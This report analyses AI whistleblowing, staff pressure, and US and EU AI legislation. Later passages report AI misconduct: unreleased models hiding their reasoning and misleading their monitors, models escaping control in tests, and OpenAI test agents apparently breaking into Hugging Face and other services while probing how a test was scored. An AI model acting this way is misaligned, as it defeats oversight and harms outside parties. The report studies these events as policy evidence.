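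An employee who sues over retaliation must show that her report probably contributed to it. The company must then prove, to a stricter standard, that it would have treated her the same way without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and normally share the reports with directors every quarter. With such a channel in 2023, OpenAI's directors might have learned more about the safety procedures that Altman allegedly misdescribed to them.

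LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies several weaknesses in the law. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, although a court can also award damages. The law doesn't cover contractors, who often test models for AI companies, or explicitly protect anyone who goes public, even when the danger is imminent. Companies may also be able to guess who sent an anonymous report. The attorney general has no clear authority to act if nothing illegal has happened, so an employee could safely report a dangerous but legal project and still no one could stop it.

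### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter about the speed of the whole industry. It warned that AI might soon automate AI research and then advance faster than people could understand or control. It asked the US government to support international cooperation on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

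The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Its website soon listed 1,171, and thezvi counted 1,224 the day after publication (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). According to the three dismissed researchers, 394 of the signatories worked at OpenAI.

The letter asked for a way to slow down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. thezvi thinks this careful wording helped it win so much support. The signatories still disagreed about what should follow. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes one Google employee who thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred planning to panicking.

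The letter is hard to treat as staff pressure on management because some of the most senior managers signed it, including Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reports that both companies welcomed the idea, while Meta declined to comment. An employee risks little by signing a letter that their chief executive has also signed, but the letter can still show worried staff how many colleagues agree with them, which makes it easier to speak up later.

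The government gave little sign of wanting to slow down. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The letter had described the same problem, that no country wants to slow down alone, but concluded that countries needed a way to slow down together.

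### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni on 1 October 2026. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, an outside organisation that was investigating an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning visible to the people who monitor them. Wang co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

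The fired researchers give different reasons for their dismissals. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Korbak wrote that OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He denies sharing the company's intellectual property. In their joint letter, Korbak and colleagues write that Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting, and that OpenAI's IT staff failed to remove her access when she asked. They say she accidentally opened a sensitive message and told the executive within minutes.

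OpenAI says all three researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which the company claims to have found a serious breach of trust beyond anything in their letter, but does not describe it. The company also says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that it forgives mistakes made in good faith.

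*The Wall Street Journal* later reported that the case began with a suspected leak. According to Free Press Journal's summary of that report, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, a September article had described a new model design that made a model's reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI suspected the three of passing design details to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, and asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on the messaging app Signal. Some of those chats had reportedly used disappearing messages. The three deny being the source and say the article damaged their own efforts to limit such designs.

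Some evidence supports OpenAI's claim that it did not dismiss the three staffers just for speaking out. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* quotes posts from early September in which Balesni put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10%, and Korbak said he was glad he could speak openly about how unhappy he was with OpenAI. Both kept their jobs for another three weeks, and hundreds of their colleagues had signed the July letter.

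On the other side, Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings but gave each a different and rather weak reason. OpenAI also refuses to explain the larger breach, so outsiders can't check its account. Both sides could be partly right, because someone doing honest safety work can still break a confidentiality rule, particularly if, as the three say, OpenAI was still writing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation while they worked.

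Their former colleagues may become more cautious whoever is right. An employee who can't tell whether the researchers were fired for leaking secrets or for talking to METR is safest doing neither. Wang warned those who remained that they "could be next", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that twenty House Democrats asked Altman at the end of October to protect whistleblowers.

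SB 53 would probably not have protected the researchers' conversations with METR, because outside evaluators are not among the recipients it covers. A warning to a manager might have been protected. If one of the three researchers had given such a warning and could show that the warning contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway.

### The dispute over unreleased models

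Staff who distrust the official channels sometimes talk to journalists anonymously. Mills (2026) described disagreements at both companies in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November, citing more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates. The sources said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. The models had become difficult, and sometimes impossible, to control in tests. Some had hidden their reasoning or given misleading explanations to the people monitoring them.

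Some sources thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted companies to stop training new models altogether. Another proposal was to keep the most advanced models inside the companies. That would stop a terrorist from using one through a public chatbot, but staff could still use it to speed up AI research, and it could still escape. The models that attacked Hugging Face had not been released.

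Anthropic similarly told Mills in its reply that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It added that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had already delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Multiple employees had told Mills that their executives seemed not to understand how severe the risks were.

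Two dozen sources can't show how common these views are among thousands of employees, and worried people are probably more likely to contact a journalist. The technical claims are easier to believe, because both companies have publicly acknowledged that models escaped their controls. Representative Greg Casar wanted Congress to hear from the employees directly, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Their testimony could provide better evidence if they were willing to give up anonymity.

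IBTimes UK also notes that Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price before the market opened that day. Nobody has shown that the report caused the fall, but staff with unsold shares might reasonably worry that the next warning would lower the price.

### Whether to stay or leave

The best argument for staying is that it keeps other options open. Someone who stays sees the test results, can fix problems directly, and can still resign later. Cautious people who leave may also make the company less cautious. Suppose 30 of 100 researchers would support a delay, and 15 of them resign. Support among the remaining 85 falls to 18%, and the company may replace those who left with people who have fewer doubts.

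The best argument for leaving is that an employee may lose her influence while her work continues to help the company build systems she thinks are dangerous. Suppose she objects to four major decisions a year and has a 5% chance of changing each one. Her chance of changing at least one in a year is 19%. But if each objection loses her enough goodwill to halve her chance the next time, her chance of changing at least one is 9% in the first year and stays below 10% however long she stays. A public resignation with a 10% chance of changing a decision would then be slightly more likely to succeed than objecting for her whole career.

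She could argue first and resign later, so an argument for leaving now must also explain why she shouldn't wait. One reason is that her work may speed up the research she fears. Another is that leaving may get harder as she receives more shares, makes more friends at work and gets used to compromises. She also has $2 million still to earn, which gives her a financial motive to believe she can do more good by staying. The belief may still be right, but she could guard against self-deception by writing down in advance what would make her resign.

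Staff who stay sometimes argue, as their companies do, that someone less careful would take their place. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, rejected that reasoning in September 2026. He resigned from Anthropic because he did not want to take part in a race to build self-improving AI, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*.

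People who resign can also take their skills elsewhere. Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024 and signed the July 2026 letter as an Anthropic employee. Anthropic began when seven OpenAI employees left over safety concerns, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*. Anthropic later held back its Mythos models for months, but it also added a strong competitor to the race, so it is hard to tell whether the employees' departure raised or lowered the total risk.

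### Whether staff pressure works

Wiblin thinks pressure from staff, journalists and campaigners has achieved a lot with modest effort. He argues that many people at AI companies want to do the right thing, and that executives fear staff will leave if they lose faith in the company. Several decisions followed such pressure, but most of them had other possible causes.

| Pressure | Decision that followed | Other possible causes |
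|---|---|---|
| November 2023: more than 700 OpenAI staff threaten to leave | Altman returns as chief executive | Pressure from Microsoft and other investors |
| May 2024: former OpenAI staff object to the ban on criticism | OpenAI drops it within days | Bad publicity |
| June 2024: "Right to Warn" asks for anonymous channels | SB 53 requires them from large developers in California | Other campaigns, and legislators' own views |
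| July 2026: "Pacing the Frontier" | OpenAI slows work on Astra in August | The model's abilities, and the Hugging Face attack |
| September 2026: Coxon resigns with a public warning | Amodei calls for an industry-wide slowdown | The Hugging Face attack, and views he already held |
| October 2026: critics attack Anthropic's draft AI bill | Anthropic promises to rewrite part of it | Much of the criticism came from outside |

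The evidence is strongest for the two earliest decisions. In both cases, people made a specific demand that OpenAI could meet immediately without giving up a product, and OpenAI met it within days.

The evidence that staff have slowed a model is much weaker. OpenAI attributed the Astra slowdown to the model's possible Critical rating, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The letter may have made that decision easier, but OpenAI already had a reason to act under its framework. Amodei had signed the July letter more than a month before Coxon resigned, so the resignation can hardly have convinced him that the industry might need to slow down.

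Resignations can also lead to promises without an obvious change in behaviour. After Leike left OpenAI in 2024, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that it would be fine if safety work delayed releases, as Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reported. In October 2026 OpenAI said it agreed with the dismissed researchers that the industry should keep models' reasoning open to monitoring, but it did not rehire them.

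A clearer test would be for many staff to threaten to leave over a particular release. If the company backed down without an incident, regulator or rival pushing it to, staff pressure would be the most likely explanation. But such a threat works only while the company needs those people. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". If AI takes over more of the research, executives will have less to fear from researchers who leave.

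## How legislators and regulators choose

A government can stop a model even if the company's managers, rivals and staff all want to carry on. Whether officials use that power depends partly on the consequences they expect for themselves. Legislators want to win elections, and regulators want to avoid scandals. Both hear more from people who have suffered a harm than from people who might suffer one.

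### Blame and credit

When a chatbot harms a child, the parents can testify at a hearing, and voters can blame the officials who failed to act. But when a law prevents an attack, the people it saved don't know it, so they can't testify in its favour. Suppose a law cuts the yearly chance of an attack from 0.1% to 0.05%. Over a four-year term, the chance of no attack rises from 99.6% to 99.8%. Voters will almost certainly see no attack with or without the law, and in that case the only difference they see is its costs.

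Fear of blame can also make officials too cautious. When a medicines regulator approves a harmful drug, the victims can be identified, but people who die waiting for a good drug it has delayed rarely know that the drug would have saved them. A regulator with the power to block AI models might similarly block too many, because a disaster would end officials' careers, while delaying a useful model would not.

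Borders further weaken the incentive to prevent global harms. California has about 39 million of the world's 8 billion people, so if a Californian law prevented $100 billion of expected harm, spread evenly across the world's population, Californians would get about $0.5 billion of the benefit. Much of the cost would fall on companies that employ people and pay taxes in the state. By contrast, a law that protects Californian children from chatbots mainly benefits families who live and vote there.

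Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's legislature, wants states to handle children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud, and the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. But the federal government has a milder version of California's problem, since only about 4% of the world's people live in the United States.

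### Why voters reward relief

The best-known evidence on how voters respond to prevention comes from floods, storms and droughts. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal spending with votes in 3,141 American counties at presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood protection, firefighter training and earthquake planning. They compared each county with itself over time, so that its usual loyalties would not distort the result, and adjusted for national swings.

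Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief, but on average did not respond to spending on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in total.

Impatience can't fully explain this, because nearly half of the benefit arrives within one election cycle. Healy and Malhotra suggest other reasons. Relief goes mostly to individuals, whereas flood defences protect whole communities. Relief also makes the news, while nobody can see the damage that a flood defence prevented. By the time a defence proves useful, the president who paid for it may have left office. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a later study, which found that people opposed preparedness because they misunderstood its advantages or didn't know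 about them, not because they lacked personal experience of disasters. If that is right, better information might change some votes.

If presidents send relief money where it will win the most votes, the original study may overstate how grateful voters would be elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra cite an earlier finding that political considerations motivated nearly half of one federal agency's relief payments.

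Flood preparedness is only partly comparable to AI risk. Officials who prevent an AI-assisted attack would also struggle to prove that they had prevented anything. But a government usually responds to AI harms by restricting companies, which costs taxpayers little and involves no payments to individuals. Floods also happen often enough for researchers to estimate how much each dollar spent on preparedness saves, and nobody can make that estimate for AI catastrophes.

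Voters may also care about AI before a disaster. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll from the midterm elections in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. This is weak evidence that voters care about catastrophic risk, because someone angry about a noisy data centre would give the same answer as someone afraid of biological weapons. The disaster study still supports a prediction that officials gain more from responding to visible harm than from preventing it, but not an estimate of how much more.

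### The Grok images

Officials moved quickly when the victims were visible. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking xAI's chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real women to show them in underwear or sexual poses. Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

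By 11 January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation on 12 January, followed by California's attorney general on 14 January and the European Commission on 26 January. In mid-January, X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people in this way.

The images resembled the harms from the billion-user chatbot in that each was local but together they were global. The problem remained visible despite the number of cases because many women could see their own picture.

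The regulators could move fast partly because they already had the laws they needed to start investigating. Ofcom used Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023, and the Commission used the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022. Britain had also passed a law in 2025 against creating such images without consent, but ministers had not brought it into force when the scandal broke, and then hurried to do so. Governments had apparently neglected prevention here too, although the harm was concrete and campaigners had warned about "nudify" apps for years.

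### The European Omnibus

The European Union then seems to have shown the same preference within a single law. The Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review. It postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff or lenders use to assess borrowers, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices, it postponed them to 2 August 2028. The law also banned AI-made intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026. The European Commission's original proposal, from November 2025, did not include this ban. The Parliament and national governments added it after the Grok scandal.

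But the postponed duties protect identifiable people too. If a biased system rejects a job applicant, the harm is near, falls on one person and comes from one product, but the applicant is unlikely to find out. The Omnibus therefore suggests that legislators act faster on visible harms than on hidden ones. It is weaker evidence that they act faster on local harms than on global ones. It also left in place the AI Act's separate duties on large-scale risks from the most powerful general-purpose models.

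The delay also happened because the technical standards that companies needed for the high-risk duties were not ready, and many companies had asked for more time. Unlike a ban on fake nude images, which needs a definition and some exceptions, a duty to manage the risks of hiring software needs agreed methods for measuring bias.

### Four bills in California and one in Utah

California offers a better comparison, because the same governor, Gavin Newsom, considered bills on both kinds of risk. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks, which would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care against mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, be able to shut the models down, and hire outside auditors. Newsom vetoed the bill that September and signed bills against sexual deepfakes the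 same month.

His later decisions complicate this apparent choice of local over global harm. A year later, he signed SB 53, which also concerns catastrophes. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. Two weeks later, he signed SB 243, on companion chatbots. It requires operators to tell users who might be misled that they are talking to a machine, to have a plan for users who mention suicide, and to remind children every three hours to take a break. People injured by a breach can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. On the same day, he vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept children from using any companion chatbot foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm.

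| Bill | Main kind of risk | What it required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Global | Reasonable care, the ability to shut models down, outside audits | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| SB 53 | Global | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | Signed in September 2025 |
| SB 243 | Local | Notices, reminders and a plan for suicidal users | Signed in October 2025 |
| AB 1064 | Local | No companion chatbots for children unless they met a strict test | Vetoed in October 2025 |
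| Utah's HB 286 | Both | Published safety and child protection plans, and incident reports | Failed in 2026 |

In the Californian cases, the strictness of the bill predicts the result better than the kind of risk does. For each kind of risk, Newsom signed a bill that mainly required disclosure and modest precautions, and vetoed one that might have kept products off the market. SB 53 and SB 243 each took roughly nine months from introduction to signature. Four well-known bills are far too few to establish a rule, but they cast doubt on the idea that legislators will act only when there is a grieving family.

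Newsom gave the difficulty of drafting as one reason for vetoing SB 1047. He objected that the bill selected models by their cost and size, although a smaller model used in a sensitive setting might be just as dangerous. He later signed SB 53, which has much the same flaw because it selects models by the computing power used to train them. He seems to have accepted an imperfect definition because the duties attached to it were lighter.

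Lobbying could also explain these cases. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and industry groups campaigned hard against AB 1064, while Anthropic endorsed SB 53. No company would publicly defend using AI to undress women in images without their consent, which may help explain why the response to Grok was so fast. Companies fight hardest against the strictest bills, so it is hard to tell whether Newsom disliked the strictness itself or gave in to industry opposition.

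The Utah bill shows that addressing child safety doesn't guarantee a bill will pass either. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), Fiefia's bill would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans, and child protection plans for popular chatbots that minors might use. It cleared a committee without dissent. Then the White House told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died. Fiefia later beat a sitting senator in his party's primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, so the bill evidently did him little harm with voters, though he may have won for other reasons. He plans to reintroduce the bill.

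Opponents of regulation don't always win. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. In 2026 Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law although a technology trade group had asked him to veto it.

### Where a catastrophe begins

SB 53 treats harm as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. As in the law's whistleblower clauses, the harm must come from a single incident in which a model gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on the most powerful models, copies this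 definition almost word for word.

The threshold covers foreseeable risks as well as harm that has already happened. The entries below are a rough reading of the definition.

| Foreseeable outcome | Does it count as catastrophic? |
|---|---|
| Expert help from a model leads to one biological attack that seriously injures 60 people | Yes |
| The same help leads to two unrelated attacks that injure 30 people each | Probably not |
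| AI agents carry out a cyberattack without human oversight and destroy $1.2 billion of property | Yes |
| The same attack destroys $900 million of property and injures 40 people | No |
| A chatbot contributes to 1,000 deaths a year in separate conversations | No |
| A chatbot produces three million sexualised images of real people | No |
| Automation puts a million people out of work | No |

Because the definition does not combine separate incidents, any number of small harms can go uncounted. A chatbot with a billion users could cost each of them $2 through bad advice, or $2 billion in total, without coming close to meeting the definition.

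The threshold can also include a risk with low expected harm while excluding one with higher expected harm. A model with a 1% yearly chance of enabling an attack that kills 60 people has an expected toll of 0.6 deaths a year. It would count as a catastrophic risk if officials considered a 1% chance "material", as the definition requires. The chatbot in the fifth row, with 1,000 deaths a year, would not count.

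The threshold is meant to determine which harms call for costly tests, audits and emergency powers, not to measure how much each harm matters. Other laws can deal with the rest. In California, for example, SB 243 covers some chatbot harms, and victims can still sue for compensation. The gap is in harms that no other law covers. Job losses are the clearest example, since they happen too gradually for a catastrophe law to cover and are usually lawful, so courts can rarely provide a remedy.

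The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in much the same form "from a source other than a foundation model" (a large general-purpose AI model). This covers information already in a textbook, but a developer can't use the exclusion just by arguing that an attacker could get the same information from a rival's chatbot. However, the FRONTIER Act's weapons clause covers only assistance that is "not publicly available", and a company might argue that a rival's public chatbot makes the assistance available. The wording could matter a great deal once several companies sell equally dangerous models.

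### The suspension of June 2026

Governments sometimes halt an AI model without a law that sets out when they can do so. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. No AI system had caused a catastrophe, and Congress had not passed such a law.

CNA does not report which legal power the government used or what danger it cited. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, has mentioned national security authorities and export controls as powers that exist apart from any new AI law. Either could in principle support such an order. The administration had banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February, so the order might have reflected concern about a global risk, the quarrel with the company, or both.

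The executive order shows that officials can act before there are any victims, which we would not expect from the account of blame and credit. Such an order needs only a few people to agree, while a law needs majorities in both chambers of Congress, and opponents have many chances to stop it. Slow legislation may therefore reflect the difficulty of passing laws more than how seriously officials take a risk.

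The models, one of which thezvi names as Fable 5, came back after the suspension, but he thinks the episode did lasting damage to relations with American allies and to American technology's reputation for reliability. He still wants the government to be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards, under a formal procedure that lets the company challenge the order quickly in court.

### Two bills for Congress

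Two proposals would create such a procedure in very different ways. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. Anthropic gave its own draft bill to a few congressional offices, and Politico published it on 16 October. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) and *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describe the main differences. BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation, summarises the FRONTIER Act's emergency powers.

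| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Anthropic's draft, as leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | The same |
| Dangers that can justify halting a model | Help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes without human oversight; loss of control | Biological weapons, cyberattacks and escape from the developer's control |
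| Who can halt a model | The Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order, if the risk is imminent | A federal judge in Washington, if the Commerce Department proves a foreseeable and imminent risk |
| Outside evaluators | Need a government licence and must show independence from the industry | Register with the government but need no licence |
| State law | No new state duties on developers for risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Similar, and states could not suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

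The two texts set identical thresholds but would give the government quite different powers. The FRONTIER Act would apparently let the Secretary of Commerce halt a model because it helped people make chemical weapons, while Anthropic's draft would let the Department do so only if one of the three listed dangers was also present.

The FRONTIER Act also contains something close to an expected harm test. Its evaluators must judge whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh the remaining risk, considering the probability and size of both. For example, a model with $20 billion of anticipated benefits and a 0.1% chance of a $5 trillion attack would pass, because the expected harm is $5 billion. If the true chance were 1%, the expected harm would be $50 billion and the model would fail. Evaluators would therefore have to estimate the kind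 of small probability that experts find hardest to agree on. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need these assessments.

### Objections to Anthropic's draft

Most of the criticism concerned the power to halt a model. The judge would have to decide every question without deferring to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI objected that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. Suppose a month's suspension costs $3 billion and avoids $5 billion of expected harm. A judge who weighed both would grant it, but one who looked only at the cost might refuse. The omission might matter less than Calvin fears, because the Department would have to prove the danger and the judge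 would hear about it anyway, but the considerations listed in the draft would still all weigh against an order.

Cimino replied that courts can act quickly in an emergency, as they already do over dangerous workplaces, and that the power to halt a model is large enough to need safeguards against abuse. He accepted that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. thezvi answered that dangerous workplaces are a poor comparison because a mistake with advanced AI may be irreversible. He also pointed out that a judge can already temporarily restrain a dangerous employer without notifying them first.

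Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI objected to the unlicensed evaluators. Since developers would choose and pay them, he expects them to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Anthropic's draft forbids payments that depend on the result, but an evaluator who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. Cimino said Anthropic was still working on ways to stop companies from shopping around. However, CNA quotes Bullock calling the proposal "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had done, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

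People objected to how Anthropic's draft treats state law, partly because the draft would be hard to update. Hashim notes that it would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. The draft might also prevent state courts from granting protection against global risks, which states have begun to seek in cases about local harm. The eight states that sued OpenAI over harm to teenagers have also asked the courts to stop it testing advanced models until it has adequate safeguards, according to thezvi.

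Critics also objected to the thresholds. thezvi argues that the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face would not have met them, because it killed nobody and did less than $1 billion of damage. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) likewise notes that no incident disclosed by the leading developers had met them.

This objection is only partly right. Cimino says the draft requires developers to report when a model breaks out of its containment and gets into outside systems, which seems to describe the Hugging Face attack. The FRONTIER Act lists "loss of control" as a reportable incident with no minimum damage, whereas SB 53 counts it only if someone is killed or injured. A near miss could also justify halting a model if officials could show that it might soon do far worse. But under Anthropic's draft they would have to prove that to a judge, and their only source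 of information from inside the company might be the evaluator it chose.

Cimino said the company had taken the thresholds from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them. He promised to reword the section on state law, and pointed out that the draft would let a court halt a model that a company uses only internally. thezvi agreed that this was a big improvement. Hashim also praised the sections on security and on AI that automates AI research. But he thinks Anthropic, after its treatment by the administration, was more concerned with protecting itself from the government than with giving the government the powers it needs.

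The FRONTIER Act has its own weaknesses. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports it, wants the government to be able to make companies fix gaps in their safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent. The penalties are also modest for the largest companies. Breaches of the reporting duties carry a maximum of $1 million per violation per day (Lori Trahan's office, 2026). A single violation lasting a year would cost at most $365 million, about half a percent of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate.

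### Where the two texts stand

The FRONTIER Act was still far from becoming law in early December 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a combined package of AI bills ready for a vote in December, but called the process "frustratingly slow".

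Trahan is now rewriting it. On 19 November she published a summary of the new version, which would override only state laws that protect people less than the federal law does, but she has not released the full text. The original already left states free to protect minors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

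No member of Congress appears to have introduced Anthropic's draft, and the company's position has changed since the leak. On 30 November Dario Amodei proposed a federal law that would set minimum standards, let states go further, and still allow lawsuits against companies that complied, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve later ones. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait itself. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes critics who think this is far too little, including Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligent AI.

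Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January lapses, and its sponsors have to introduce it again. Democrats will control both chambers by then. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects this to improve the chances of AI legislation, which Republicans have long followed President Trump in resisting. But Democrats will have 56 senators, and they would normally need 60 to bring a bill to a vote. Overriding a Trump veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and about 30 Republican votes in the House.

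## What a visible incident changes

A serious accident can change how legislators vote, and it can lead a company to stop work that the law allows. The idea that people might lose control of an AI system was mostly a forecast until July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. People worried about loss of control could then cite an actual case, with a known date, victim and responsible firm.

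A manager who wants a delay can point to a visible incident such as the attack instead of defending a disputed probability, and an executive who refuses can no longer claim that nobody could have known. The attack also caused local harm, so it mattered even to people who give little weight to catastrophes.

An incident should also change estimates of the risk. Suppose engineers think it equally likely that agents escape in one test in 10,000 or one in 100. If exactly one of the first 100 tests ends in an escape, the higher rate becomes about 97% likely.

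### Near misses

People often find an incident reassuring when it does little damage. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley asked participants to judge a manager who had cut corners on an uncrewed space mission. The manager's decisions were always the same, but the mission either succeeded, failed, or avoided failure only by luck. Participants judged the lucky manager about as favourably as the successful one, and more favourably than the one whose mission failed.

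Dillon and Tinsley also had people operate a simulated Mars rover. According to *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen, 2011), there was a 95% chance of a severe sandstorm and a 40% chance that driving through one would wreck the rover's wheels, so driving on carried a 38% risk of disaster. About three-quarters of those who knew that the rover had survived earlier storms chose to drive, compared with 13% of those who had no such information. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that earlier escapes made the same odds feel less dangerous. Participants already had the odds, which weakens the objection that a rover with a good record may be sturdier than its designers thought.

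A harmless escape is very weak evidence about how bad the next one could be, because a single escape would probably be harmless whether one in 50 leads to a catastrophe or only one in 5,000 does. In the first case 98% of escapes would be harmless, and in the second 99.98% would be.

Whether a near miss makes people more careful depends on how they interpret it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people took fewer precautions when they saw a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen, and more when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. An investigation can therefore turn a near miss into a warning by showing what limited the damage. A safeguard that worked as designed is some evidence of safety, but if the damage was small because of where the accident happened, the next one may be much worse.

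### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, the outside organisation that investigated, counted about 1,200 agents in the test, about 700 of which joined the attack. METR thought these agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

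Fortune (2026) reported that the agents also got into four other services, and that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated played a major part.

The incident harmed Hugging Face, and it was a near miss for the kind of catastrophe that worries experts. No safeguard had steered the agents towards a target where a break-in would kill nobody. Agents with the same abilities could have done far more damage in the systems of a hospital or a power company.

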